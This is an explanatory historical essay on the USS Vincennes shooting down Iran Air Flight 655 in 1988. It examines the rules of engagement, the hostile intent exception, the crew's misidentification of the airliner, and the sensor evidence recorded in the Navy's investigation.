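# Self-defense authority under time pressure: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

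## The shootdown in outline and the setting in which it happened

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. Both hit, and the aircraft fell into the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people aboard died. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the cruiser and turned the firing key, believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship. His orders let him fire if he judged that an attack was imminent, and he had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of the aircraft.

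Most of the public record of that decision comes from the Navy's own inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry and signed its findings on 28 July 1988.

### The war at sea

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and in 1984 the fighting spread to merchant shipping. Iraq had bought Exocet anti-ship missiles from France the year before and used them against tankers carrying Iranian oil, hoping to cut Iran's revenue and force an end to the ground war. Iran struck tankers in return. Fogarty's investigators counted 187 attacks on shipping by Iranian aircraft and warships from March 1984 onward. Fighters carried out most of them, but after August 1986 Iran rarely sent fighters against ships, apparently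 to save aircraft, and by 1987 the usual attacker was a small fast boat with machine guns and rockets. The last confirmed air attack before the shootdown came on 2 February 1988, when two Iranian F-4 fighters fired Maverick missiles at a Liberian tanker about 30 nautical miles from where Vincennes later launched. An air attack was therefore a real possibility in these waters, though no longer common.

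In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had been re-registered under the American flag. Iran regarded the escorts as a provocation because they hampered its retaliation for Iraqi strikes. Iranian mines damaged the tanker Bridgeton in July 1987 and the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in April 1988.

The worst American loss came on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles into the frigate USS Stark off the Saudi coast, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. According to Hunt and Arevalo (2022), writing for the Navy's history office, the first missile failed to explode but cut the water lines for firefighting and spilled its fuel through the ship. The second exploded about 25 seconds later, and the spilled fuel fed the explosion. Iraq, then on friendly terms with Washington, apologized and claimed that the pilot had mistaken the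 frigate for an Iranian tanker.

After the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement (orders that state when, against whom and how a unit may use force), which emphasized that a captain did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling aircraft over the Gulf to monitor two distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. Fogarty counted the memory of the Stark among the pressures on Rogers fourteen months after the attack.

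A second, more recent precedent came on 18 April 1988, when American forces attacked two Iranian offshore oil installations in retaliation for the mining of Samuel B. Roberts. Iranian ships and aircraft came out to fight, and the Americans sank or badly damaged two frigates and a missile boat that day. Eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas during the battle. One kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings, and the cruiser's crew fired missiles and damaged it. Most of the action took place in the same area as the later shootdown. Rogers, who reached the Gulf a month afterwards, told Fogarty that on 3 July he had in mind the April battle, when Iranian fighters had flown during surface combat.

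### The warnings and the gunboat fight

Bandar Abbas was the only active joint military and civil airfield in Iran's part of the southern Gulf. Ten airline flights were due to leave it on 3 July. On 25 June Iran moved F-14s there from their home base at Bushehr, farther up the coast. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, puts the number at three; Fogarty wrote of at least one and possibly two or three. Over the next week American intelligence logged an F-14 patrol from Bandar Abbas every day.

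The F-14s that the United States supplied to Iran before the 1979 revolution were air-to-air fighters, with no equipment for attacking ships or other surface targets. Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, notes that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted them with air-to-surface missiles. Analysts judged it possible because Iranian engineers had improvised such fittings on other types of aircraft. To attack with ordinary bombs, an F-14 would have had to come within about two nautical miles of its target.

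Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander and Rogers's superior, sent his ships several warnings in these weeks from his flagship, USS Coronado, in Bahrain. On 18 June he cautioned them to expect "more aggressive behavior" and passed on reports that Iran planned to refit F-4s to attack surface targets. A message two days later described Iranian work on anti-ship weapons. A 26 June message about the F-14s described them as "an increased threat to allied aircraft" but did not mention ships. Iraq then increased its strikes on Iranian oil facilities and tankers, and on 30 June and 1 July Vincennes received notice to expect retaliation, mainly by small boats. There were also reports that Iran was training pilots for suicide missions.

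There was also a warning of some unusual attack over the weekend of 4 July, the American national holiday. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited it among the points in Rogers's favor when he endorsed Fogarty's findings, but he remarked in the same passage that Muslim and American holidays inevitably brought such reports. Warnings issued at every holiday are little evidence of an attack on any particular one, yet both Rogers and his air warfare adviser named this one among their reasons for believing they faced an attack. Fogarty found no sign from the ship's sensors or from outside sources that Iran was about to launch aircraft against anyone on the morning of the shootdown.

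On 2 July several small boats attacked a Danish merchant ship, the Karama Maersk, and withdrew after the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery fired a warning shot. Early the next day Montgomery's crew saw seven boats approach a Pakistani merchant vessel. They soon counted thirteen boats in three groups and heard explosions to the north. The officer in charge of surface operations sent Vincennes toward the scene, and its helicopter went ahead to watch. At about 9:15 ship's time the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired on them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about a hundred yards away.

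Rogers headed north at high speed with Montgomery, and the pursuit took Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters. Two boats turned toward the American ships. When Rogers asked to open fire, Less first asked whether the boats were leaving, and Rogers answered that they were closing. Vincennes opened fire at 9:43 (06:43 GMT, the time standard Fogarty used). Accounts differ on who provoked the fight. Flight 655 took off four minutes after the gun battle began, and the missiles struck at 9:54. The cruiser's guns did not stop until 10:03, so the battle continued throughout the flight.

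### The ship and the people who ran it

Vincennes was sent to the Gulf at short notice. The Navy pulled it out of a fleet exercise on 20 April, and it sailed five days later, missing two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. Fogarty nonetheless found the ship and crew at the highest grade of readiness, but the ship had not been in combat before 3 July.

According to Cox, the Secretary of Defense approved the deployment of the Vincennes over the objection of the Navy's senior admiral, Carlisle Trost, and no cruiser of this type had worked in such confined water before. Crowe defended the choice by arguing that an Aegis cruiser was the Navy's most capable ship against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles, which could reach shipping within seconds of launch. Cox also reports that Rogers handled his ship aggressively and repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role, and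 that the cruiser had been nicknamed "robo-cruiser".

The ship was valuable because of Aegis, its combined radar, computer and missile system. Aegis could follow many aircraft at long range, pass their tracks automatically to other ships and guide missiles against them, but it could not tell what kind of aircraft it was following. Its radar operators could not judge a contact's size, and Crowe stressed that people still had to judge the aircraft's type. The radar's long range normally gives the crew time to do this. Most of that time is lost near an enemy airfield, because an aircraft is already close when it takes off.

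The crew worked with Aegis in the combat information center, a darkened room where sensor reports come together and officers control the weapons. Four large screens at the front displayed each track's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to select it and read the figures on a console's small screen, or hear it from a colleague who had.

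Four people in that room mattered most to what followed. Rogers sat before the large screens and held the authority to release weapons. The air warfare adviser, known by the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", sat at his left and assessed air threats for him, but also had to report by radio to Less. The identification supervisor queried aircraft electronically and proposed identifications. The tactical information coordinator kept the tracks in order and called out range and altitude over an internal voice circuit. That circuit was meant for a handful of coordinators, but many other stations had plugged into it, and witnesses told Fogarty it was hard to get information across.

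Rogers had arranged the room this way on the voyage out because he wanted his best air defense officer, who had five years aboard, beside him. Until then, the anti-air warfare coordinator had run the ship's own air defense. The move left that post to an officer who had learned the job mainly by doing it. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, concluded in his review that under stress the change had removed a second check on reports from the consoles. Rogers seldom used his own console readout and relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to read one.

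The identification supervisor's main instrument was IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The ship transmits a radio query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft automatically replies with a code number. Crews call this reply a "squawk". Replies come in several modes. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, in which air traffic controllers assign each flight a code. The tower at Bandar Abbas gave Flight 655 the code 6760. The crew of Vincennes had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were replying in Mode II with the code 1100.

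Airbus told the investigation that it had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II, so a genuine Mode II reply would be strong evidence that a contact was not an airliner. A Mode III reply is much weaker evidence that a contact is not a fighter, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed airline routes. The F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April had not replied in any mode. Either reply is useful only if a person or computer matches it to the right aircraft.

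The crew had little practice at telling an airliner from an Iranian fighter in this way. In an exercise off the Philippines on 9 May, they had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic, but mainly by Mode IV, a coded military reply that identifies American and allied aircraft. Mode IV could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither could send the reply.

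### What the investigators had to work with

Fogarty was director of policy and plans at Central Command, the headquarters above Less's task force. Crist appointed him on the day of the shootdown. He reached Bahrain with five other officers on 5 July, interviewed crews aboard the ships, and held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July. Crist and Crowe then reviewed his findings, and the Secretary of Defense approved them with changes on 19 August. All these men belonged to the chain of command whose conduct was at issue, which is a reason to treat the report's verdicts on blame more cautiously than its measurements.

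The Vincennes's computers recorded data from the radar, the command system and the weapons controls on magnetic tapes. A courier took the tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts reconstructed the airliner's position, speed, altitude and IFF replies second by second. They could also tell which buttons many of the console operators had pressed. The head of the team called the data "as good as any data" they had ever worked with, but the tapes had an important gap because they held no usable record of what Rogers and his air warfare adviser had done at their consoles. The other ships supplied no data tapes, though testimony from the frigate USS Sides agreed with the Vincennes recordings on the airliner's climb and its Mode III code.

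The second body of evidence was testimony. Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending, but the tapes showed it climbing. At Fogarty's request, the Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to judge whether stress had affected what the crew perceived and reported, but they arrived after the hearings had closed.

Fogarty asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorders, its wreckage and an official passenger list, but never received them. Without this evidence, it is unclear whether the pilots heard any of the American radio warnings. The Navy also blacked out the names of most of the crew in the report and at first withheld other parts. According to Cox, these included the fact that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

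The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, carried out a separate inquiry that year. The *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) include its finding that the airliner's crew was properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly. In March 1989 the agency's council, which had the inquiry's report, adopted a resolution that called the destruction of the airliner accidental and attributed it to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". The resolution is reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

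## What the captain was authorized to decide on his own

Rogers's rules of engagement determined whether he had to identify the aircraft before firing at it. At first the public could read almost none of them. An early release of the Fogarty report by the U.S. Department of Defense contains two findings about the rules, that the ship carried a current copy and that a captain's primary responsibility was to defend his ship. A bracketed note marks the rest as deleted. A fuller release restores most of the text but still redacts three of the eight paragraphs on aircraft.

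### The identification rule and its exception

The United States was not at war with Iran, so Rogers operated under peacetime rules. Colonel Hays Parks, an Army lawyer who had helped write such rules for more than a decade, traced their history in a May 1989 article for *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. He wrote that a decade earlier the rules had been in a disorder "only slightly short of anarchy", and that the Navy's senior admiral had ordered a study to gather them into one document. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a worldwide set for naval forces in 1981 and replaced it in June 1986 with one meant for land and air forces as well. Regional commanders adapted the 1986 rules to their own waters and chose from a long list of supplementary measures.

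Central Command set out the rules for the Gulf in a message of 23 May 1988, three days after Vincennes joined Less's task force. An older operation order from the Navy's Middle East Force covered how to warn an approaching craft and when to fire. An air defense order of 14 May set out how crews should label aircraft on their displays. Rogers's crew had practiced the rules in three exercises between 6 and 20 May.

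Fogarty found that Central Command, Less and the commanders on the scene could each declare a foreign force hostile when circumstances required immediate defensive action and left no time to communicate with superiors. Rogers therefore had pre-delegated authority, meaning he had permission in advance to act on his own judgment.

A commander also had to make a positive identification of an aircraft, establishing what it was, before declaring it hostile and engaging it. The rule protected everyone else who used the Gulf. D. P. O'Connell, an authority on the law of the sea whom Parks quotes, had observed in 1984 that neutral ships keep their right of passage in limited wars, where threats are hardest to identify.

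A commander could skip identification only if the aircraft was committing a hostile act or demonstrating hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force already under way. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent attack, which an officer infers from behavior before anyone has fired. The released findings use both terms without defining either. Because hostile intent is an officer's conclusion about what someone else is going to do, other people cannot confirm it the way they can confirm a hostile act.

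Put together, the rules gave a captain these options when an aircraft approached from Iran:

| What the captain believes | Must he identify the aircraft first? | May he fire on his own authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Type unknown, no sign of an attack | Yes | No. The crew keeps watching, querying and warning it |
| An Iranian fighter, no sign of an attack | He already has | No. Its identity alone does not call for immediate defense |
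| Type unknown, attack imminent (hostile intent) | No | Yes, if it keeps closing after a warning |
| Type unknown, attack under way (hostile act) | No | Yes |

The identification rule is weakest in cases of hostile intent, because the officer whose judgment it is meant to check also decides whether it applies. The rule exists to stop him from firing because of a mistaken belief about what is approaching, but the hostile intent exception applies as soon as he believes it is about to attack.

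The two judgments also affect each other, so a single error can satisfy the rules at every step. An aircraft that flies toward a warship and does not answer the radio looks threatening if it is a fighter and ordinary if it is an airliner on its usual route. A crew that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter will therefore tend to see hostile intent, and that finding removes the duty to identify the aircraft.

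Some exception to the identification rule was unavoidable, because a captain who had to identify the type of every attacker before shooting would sometimes be hit first. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and Fogarty concluded that naval weapons could often react faster than sensors could evaluate a target. But the released text sets no minimum evidence for invoking the exception. It does not require a second officer to agree, a second check of the instruments, or any particular number of warning signs. The exception also meant that the identification rule had little effect in a sudden encounter. A commander on the scene could declare an aircraft hostile only when he had to defend himself at once, and in that situation he would nearly always be relying on the exception already.

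### Hostile intent before and after the shot

The same rules covered the gunboat fight that morning, where Rogers had firmer evidence. He told investigators that the boats had already committed a hostile act by firing on his helicopter. He had also identified them, because the helicopter's crew picked out the group that had fired and gave the ship the group's position before flying back. The rules allowed helicopters to go closer to Iranian craft than ships could in order to identify them by eye. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward him. A separate provision let a ship pursue attackers into Iranian waters for as long as they remained an imminent threat.

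With the airliner he had no hostile act to go on and nobody in a position to look. Everything depended on inferred intent.

The Navy had long accepted that such an inference could justify shooting first. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, describes the fight between the destroyer USS Maddox and three North Vietnamese torpedo boats in August 1964. The boats were approaching the destroyer at high speed, about 28 miles off the coast. The destroyer's crew fired three shots as a warning and to find the range, and opened fire in earnest three minutes later. The boats launched four torpedoes, all of which missed. The launch gave the crew's judgment some support, although the boats were already under fire by then.

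Often no such support can appear, because a shot that stops an attack also destroys the best evidence that one was coming. After the missiles hit Flight 655, Less's headquarters first reported a confirmed kill of an Iranian F-14. A report about seven hours later called the aircraft a "probable" F-14 and noted that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. Had Vincennes shot down a real F-14 on a routine patrol, no airliner would have gone missing, and the judgment of hostile intent might never have been challenged. A navy that counts its mistakes under such a rule will therefore undercount them.

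### What changed after the Stark

Admiral Crowe wrote that the rules commanders received after the attack on the Stark "clarified their authority" to take protective measures when someone showed hostile intent. The revised rules also stressed their "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people.

The word "clarified" seems accurate, because the permission to fire first was older. Parks points out that the Navy's 1973 regulations already recognized a right to act first against an immediate threat. The Middle East Force's operation order, part of which dates from September 1986, has a paragraph on contacts that keep approaching after a warning. Under it, self-defense is "an inherent right and responsibility" if the captain judges that an attack is imminent, and the paragraph ends with the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

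Parks attributed the deaths aboard the Stark to a failure to follow prescribed procedures, not to bad rules, drawing on the Navy's investigation and a House committee report. He added that the attack nonetheless had "a chilling effect on interpretation of ROE authority" among those who had to use it ("ROE" means rules of engagement). If he was right, the revision responded to a failure of execution by stressing a permission that captains already had. Such emphasis can matter as much as a new permission, because a captain who reads that he may fire first, and that protecting his crew is his unambiguous responsibility, has reason to fear blame for waiting.

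The notice to airmen issued with the revision shifted part of the burden onto pilots by warning that failing to answer, or flying in a threatening manner, could put an aircraft at risk from American defensive measures. Crowe complained that few airlines rerouted their flights. The notice could make an aircraft's silence look more suspicious, on the theory that an innocent crew had been told to answer, but that reasoning held only if the crew was listening.

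### The default label and the attacker who looks normal

The air defense order of 14 May required crews to label every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", including airliners leaving Bandar Abbas. An operator on Vincennes gave Flight 655 this label as it crossed the coast, before anyone had suggested it was an F-14. A military transport that took off a few minutes later got the same label.

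An aircraft could be labeled an "assumed enemy" without being declared hostile. Under the text of the rules, if it showed no hostile intent, it still had to be identified before anyone could fire at it. This distinction was hard to maintain in practice. Crowe, defending Rogers, argued that the mistaken F-14 identification had made little difference. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have kept its default label, and as long as it remained possibly hostile the captain "would be obligated to treat it in the same manner" as an F-14. He also held that Rogers had every right to suspect a link with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and wrote that "the proof never came."

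That argument helps Rogers, but it is a serious criticism of the guidance. The written rules put the burden of proof on the officer who wanted to fire. If Crowe was right, a label based only on where a flight began shifted that burden to the airliner, whose crew may not have known that anyone was questioning them. General Crist seems to have seen the problem. In his review, he undertook to correct the directives that applied the label to "all" tracks from Iran (the quotation marks are his). The same paragraph mentions the criteria for relabeling a track as commercial, but they are redacted.

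This default had a precedent. After the attack on the destroyer Maddox, according to Bouchard, the Navy told it and a second ship to treat North Vietnamese forces as belligerents "from first detection". But those orders concerned a navy that had just attacked, while the label in the Gulf covered all Iranian air traffic, including flights from an airfield that airliners used every day.

A passage in the operation order, dated September 1986, made it harder still to conclude that an aircraft was harmless. It listed terrorist or suicide attack as the most serious threat in the Gulf. The most likely attacker, according to the passage, was something like a cargo aircraft or a civilian boat that would appear to be operating in a "normal" manner until it struck. The order rated open attack by Iranian or Iraqi combat aircraft as a lesser but still serious danger, eight months before an Iraqi combat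 aircraft hit the Stark.

Flying in an airline corridor is ordinarily good evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, because few attackers would be there. It is much weaker evidence once a crew expects attackers to imitate airliners. Crowe reasoned this way when he called the corridor "secondary information at best" and remarked that an attacker would probably prefer to be in one if it confused his target. Fogarty went further, writing that commanders could not disregard an aircraft heading for their ship even if it was transmitting a civil code and flying a civil route.

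Meanwhile, Less's staff told arriving ships to be concerned about aircraft that deviated from the normal pattern. Each piece of advice is sensible alone, but together they can lead a crew to count odd behavior as a sign of attack and give ordinary behavior no weight. That is inconsistent, because if leaving the usual pattern is evidence of an attack, keeping to it must be at least weak evidence against one.

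Very little could show that an aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty named visual identification, and he thought a crew would probably not consider an aircraft above 25,000 feet a threat. Air traffic control had assigned Flight 655 an altitude of 14,000 feet for its short flight across the Gulf.

### Warnings short of firing

Between suspicion and firing, the operation order placed a series of warnings. Captains were not to stop after one step. If a contact did not respond to the radio, they were to do something to attract its attention, and the order listed the means:

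- lock a fire control radar onto it
- turn the ship so that its weapons could bear
- fire flares
- flash signal lamps or searchlights
- train the guns on it
- fire warning shots, timed to burst away from the target

An airline crew would have noticed few of these steps. Airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects a radar lock, and Fogarty recorded that Navy ships did not expect an airliner to react to one. The other steps work only if the pilots can see the ship. Visibility that morning was an estimated 8 to 10 miles, and Flight 655 was about 10 miles away when Vincennes fired its missiles. In effect, an airliner could receive a warning only by radio, and Vincennes sent several without getting a reply.

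The final step in the order was the paragraph on self-defense, which applied if the captain was "confident that the warning has been received" and the contact continued to close. Taken literally, this condition would have protected an aircraft whose crew had not heard the warning. Fogarty observed that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away, and if it does neither, a captain has no reason to be confident that it heard. But the self-defense paragraph itself required only that the captain had warned the contact away and judged an attack imminent. Commanders' actions matched this second wording, under which an aircraft's silence counts against it whatever the reason.

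It is unclear how much weight the aircraft's silence deserved. Less briefed new arrivals that, on the military distress frequency, "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". If neither a fighter nor an airliner would reply on that frequency, silence there could not help tell them apart. The civil distress frequency was a better test, provided the airline's pilots were listening to it.

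The system of challenges did work against military aircraft. On 2 July the cruiser USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14. Between 2 June and 2 July American ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews therefore had little practice challenging airliners, which they might hit by mistake. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. Its pilot acknowledged the call, turned as directed, and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

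### A right, a permission and the people who used it

The phrase "inherent right and responsibility" conflates a ship's right to defend itself with delegated authority. The right of self-defense does not come from the ship's orders, and a crew under fire may shoot back without permission. Delegated authority is permission from a superior to act on one's own assessment, and the superior can narrow or revoke it.

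Parks distinguished between a commander's legal rights, his authority under the rules, and how he chose to use them. His example was an American exercise off Libya in 1981. The law and the exercise's rules allowed the task force commander to fire on any Libyan force that showed hostile intent, but he chose to wait for a hostile act. On the first day, American fighters made about 30 interceptions against more than 100 Libyan fighters. In Parks's view, all of the Libyan fighters clearly showed hostile intent, but the Americans held their fire. On the second day, two Libyan aircraft launched missiles at a pair of Navy F-14s, which shot both aircraft down. At the time, a Libyan missile boat was within range of an American destroyer with one of its missile doors open. The destroyer's crew had the boat targeted but did not fire, and the boat closed the door and left.

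The example shows that superiors can limit a force's authority to fire more tightly than the law does, and that such restraint can succeed. It does not prove that Rogers could have waited as long, because the Americans off Libya had fighters beside the aircraft they were judging and had chosen when to go there to test a territorial claim.

A defense of Rogers has to rest on his permission to act on his own judgment that an attack was coming, provided that he formed that judgment properly. It cannot rest on a right to repel an air attack, because nobody was attacking his ship from the air. Consistent with this distinction, Fogarty found the engagement within the rules "based upon the information presented to Captain Rogers", and he recommended no change to them.

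Rogers's standing orders of January 1988 allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons aboard Vincennes. The tactical action officer directed the ship's fighting under Rogers and was occupied with the gunboats on 3 July. The orders specifically withheld that power from the air warfare adviser. Crist described Rogers's style as "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless the commander overrules them, and noted that it made Rogers depend more heavily on what his adviser told him. The finding of hostile intent that authorized firing therefore came mostly from people who could not release weapons themselves.

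Less was the only person above the ship whom Rogers could consult about an unknown aircraft. The officer in charge of air defense for the whole task force would have been the natural choice, but Less had given that job to Rogers. Rogers asked for Less's concurrence (a superior's agreement to an action a subordinate proposes) and received it, although the rules let him act without it.

### Control from a distance

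Political scientists have studied rules of engagement as a way for leaders to govern people they cannot supervise in the moment. In the usual vocabulary, a principal grants authority to an agent, and the terms of the grant are the mandate. Bouchard, whose Stanford dissertation appeared five months after the shootdown, treats the rules as a mechanism of indirect control. In his theory, a crisis runs on three levels at once: between national leaders, between major military commands, and between the forces on the scene. The levels become "decoupled" when commanders on the scene make decisions that differ from those the political leaders would have made to serve their own aims. He lists seven possible causes, including a fast-moving tactical situation, ambiguous orders, and inappropriate guidance in the mechanisms of control.

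Two of these fit the Vincennes easily. Events moved fast, and the default label together with the passage about normal-looking attackers could fairly be called inappropriate guidance. It is harder to say whether the case counts as decoupling, because Bouchard also requires that the decision diverge from what the leaders wanted. No one in Washington wanted an airliner destroyed, yet Crowe concluded that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". These are compatible because Crowe was judging the decision on the facts as Rogers believed them to be. A mandate of this kind can tie an agent closely to his principal's wishes and still, if the agent is wrong about the facts, produce an outcome the principal would have badly wanted to prevent.

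Hayes (1989) took a compatible view in *Naval Rules of Engagement*, drawing on his service as a naval officer and on the use of the rules in the Gulf. In his view, the rules provide the framework for managing force, but other factors play a significant part in a decision to use it.

Parks did not think tighter drafting of the rules would have helped. When he wrote, commanders in the fleet were frustrated because they wanted unequivocal guidance about when they could shoot and also the widest possible latitude. After Navy F-14s shot down two Libyan fighters in January 1989, some critics outside the fleet feared that Washington had adopted a looser standard. Parks answered that the standard was not new. He argued that the only clear line is the one an opponent crosses by firing first. Short of that, he wrote, no wording can replace the judgment of the person on the scene, and added rules mostly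 take away latitude that person may need. He compared the problem to police officers' use of deadly force.

This argument is persuasive against rules that try to list every circumstance in which an officer may shoot, but weaker against rules that require a check before he does. In Parks's own example of such a check, American pilots over North Vietnam had to identify enemy fighters by eye before engaging them, partly because aircraft carrying other countries' diplomats used the same airspace. The rule specified what a pilot had to know before firing, but left him to decide when to fire. Pilots lost much of the advantage of their long-range missiles under this rule. It also required a pilot on the scene to look, and there was none over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July.

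Later American rules kept the structure of the 1988 rules. The Joint Chiefs' June 2005 standing rules of engagement define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property under their protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede an American mission. People at any level of command may judge whether a use of force is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to American forces at the time. Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous.

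That last provision is looser than Rogers needed, since he believed an attack was moments away. The reference to facts "known" at the time doesn't settle cases like his, because much of what his crew thought they knew was false. The definitions also give no standard, even a rough one, for how sure an officer must be.

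## The seven minutes: what the sensors recorded and what the crew reported

The Airbus used for Flight 655 arrived at Bandar Abbas from Tehran at 8:40 that morning, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. It was due to leave for Dubai at 9:50 local time but took off at 10:17, or 06:47 GMT. The missiles hit it seven minutes later.

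The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report combines the ship's computer tapes with other evidence. Separate recorders ran on the ship's external radio circuits, so the investigators had the exact wording of the warnings. The list of recorded circuits includes no internal ones, and what crew members told each other is known mainly from their testimony. In the table, italics mark entries based only on testimony. Distances in this section are in nautical miles and speeds in knots.

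| GMT | Range | Recorded altitude and speed | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | *Talk of an F-4 or F-14 taking off* | An operator enters "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft, 232 | Vincennes challenges an Iranian patrol plane to the west | *The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule* |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft, 303 | First warning to the airliner, on the military distress frequency | |
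| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 | First warning on the civil distress frequency. *The supervisor reports Mode II 1100 and a possible F-14* | *An operator tags the track "F-14" on the large screen* |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft, 353 | The air warfare adviser tells Less that the ship will fire at 20 miles. One warning on each frequency. *An officer calls "possible COMAIR"* | *Rogers raises a hand in reply* |
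| 06:52 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 to 10,000 ft, 360 | Two military warnings and one civil | *Rogers holds fire and orders a fire control radar onto the aircraft* |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 ft, 371 to 382 | Sides sends a civil warning. *Reports of descent* | *Rogers decides to fire.* The anti-air warfare coordinator presses wrong buttons |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 ft, 380 | Last military warning, in the seconds that follow | More wrong buttons |
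| 06:54:05 | | Still climbing | | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft, 385 | | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft, 383 | | The first missile hits |

### From takeoff to the F-14 label

The radar's first report placed the aircraft over the runway. The ship's system correctly read its transponder code as Mode III 6760 and never recorded any other reply from the aircraft. The identification supervisor and an air controller both remembered the code as 6675. Fogarty attributed the errors to imperfect recall.

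When the track appeared, the supervisor checked the airline schedule at his console. Less's staff had first sent flight times to the ships five days earlier. Their message listed Flight 655 for Tuesdays and Sundays at 9:50 local time (06:20 GMT), and 3 July was a Sunday. A supervisor looking for a flight due at 06:47 would have found none. A late Flight 655 was the only airliner that fitted, because the next departure listed for that day was not until 12:40.

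The time zones made the comparison harder. Iranian time ran half an hour ahead of the ship's clocks, which read 9:47 at takeoff. The printed departure time of 9:50 seemed to nearly match the ship's clock unless it was converted to ship's time, which made it 9:20, 27 minutes before the actual takeoff. Fogarty's findings do not give the supervisor's reasoning.

Talk of fighters began before anyone reported a military transponder reply. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing of a "possible F-4" and passed it to other ships by radio. Other crew members believed they had heard "F-14" from the compartment where specialists monitor foreign signals, but the man on duty there denied reporting one. Fogarty thought the first alert probably came from that compartment. Crist qualified this in his review, pointing out that the supervisor's own report was enough to establish the label,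 whoever had spoken first.

The only other "assumed enemy" in the air was an Iranian P-3 patrol plane about 64 miles to the west. Vincennes challenged it on both distress frequencies at 06:48. Its crew answered that they were on a search mission and would stay clear. The air warfare adviser still counted the P-3 as evidence of an attack because it later turned toward the ship, as if to supply an attacker with targeting information.

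At 06:50 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 and Mode II 1100, the code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Many people in the room remembered the report. The tactical information coordinator said he queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he still reported an F-14 to other ships. Within the same minute, the adviser told Less that one was inbound.

At that moment in the gun battle, a round jammed in the forward gun. The officer fighting the boats put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

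### How a military reply became attached to an airliner

The supervisor read transponder replies on a small separate display called the remote control indicator. It shows replies from one area at a time, set by a control called the range gate. When the supervisor selected the new track, the gate was over Bandar Abbas, where the aircraft was. The gate does not follow a selected aircraft, so an operator has to move it by hand.

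The tapes show that he left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner covered roughly seven miles in that time at its recorded speeds. The symbol on his main screen moved with the plane, but the indicator was still picking up replies from around the airfield. Any Mode II reply from there would have looked to him as if it came from the aircraft he had selected.

An aircraft parked more than 40 miles away should have been below the ship's radio horizon. But that morning the air near the sea was forming ducts, layers that bend radio waves so that they follow the surface past the horizon. The military's Joint Electronic Warfare Center used the ship's weather readings to calculate that one duct reached up to about 78 feet and another to about 485 feet. Both helped carry the frequencies used for IFF. The radar data on the tapes confirmed that signals were traveling unusually far.

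A military transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground could therefore have sent the reply. Fogarty also noted that the C-130 transport that took off as the Vincennes launched its missiles was replying with code 11 in Mode I, another military mode. An operator might confuse that with code 1100 in Mode II.

The tapes show how the error could have happened but not who sent the reply. Readings on the indicator do not always pass into the ship's track files, and the files held no Mode II reply for this aircraft. Crist accepted that a signal had appeared only once. He called the ducting explanation plausible but said the signal's source could not be verified. The crew disagreed about the timing. The supervisor placed the reading three or four minutes before the engagement, while another operator remembered a single Mode II reply when the aircraft was at 20 miles.

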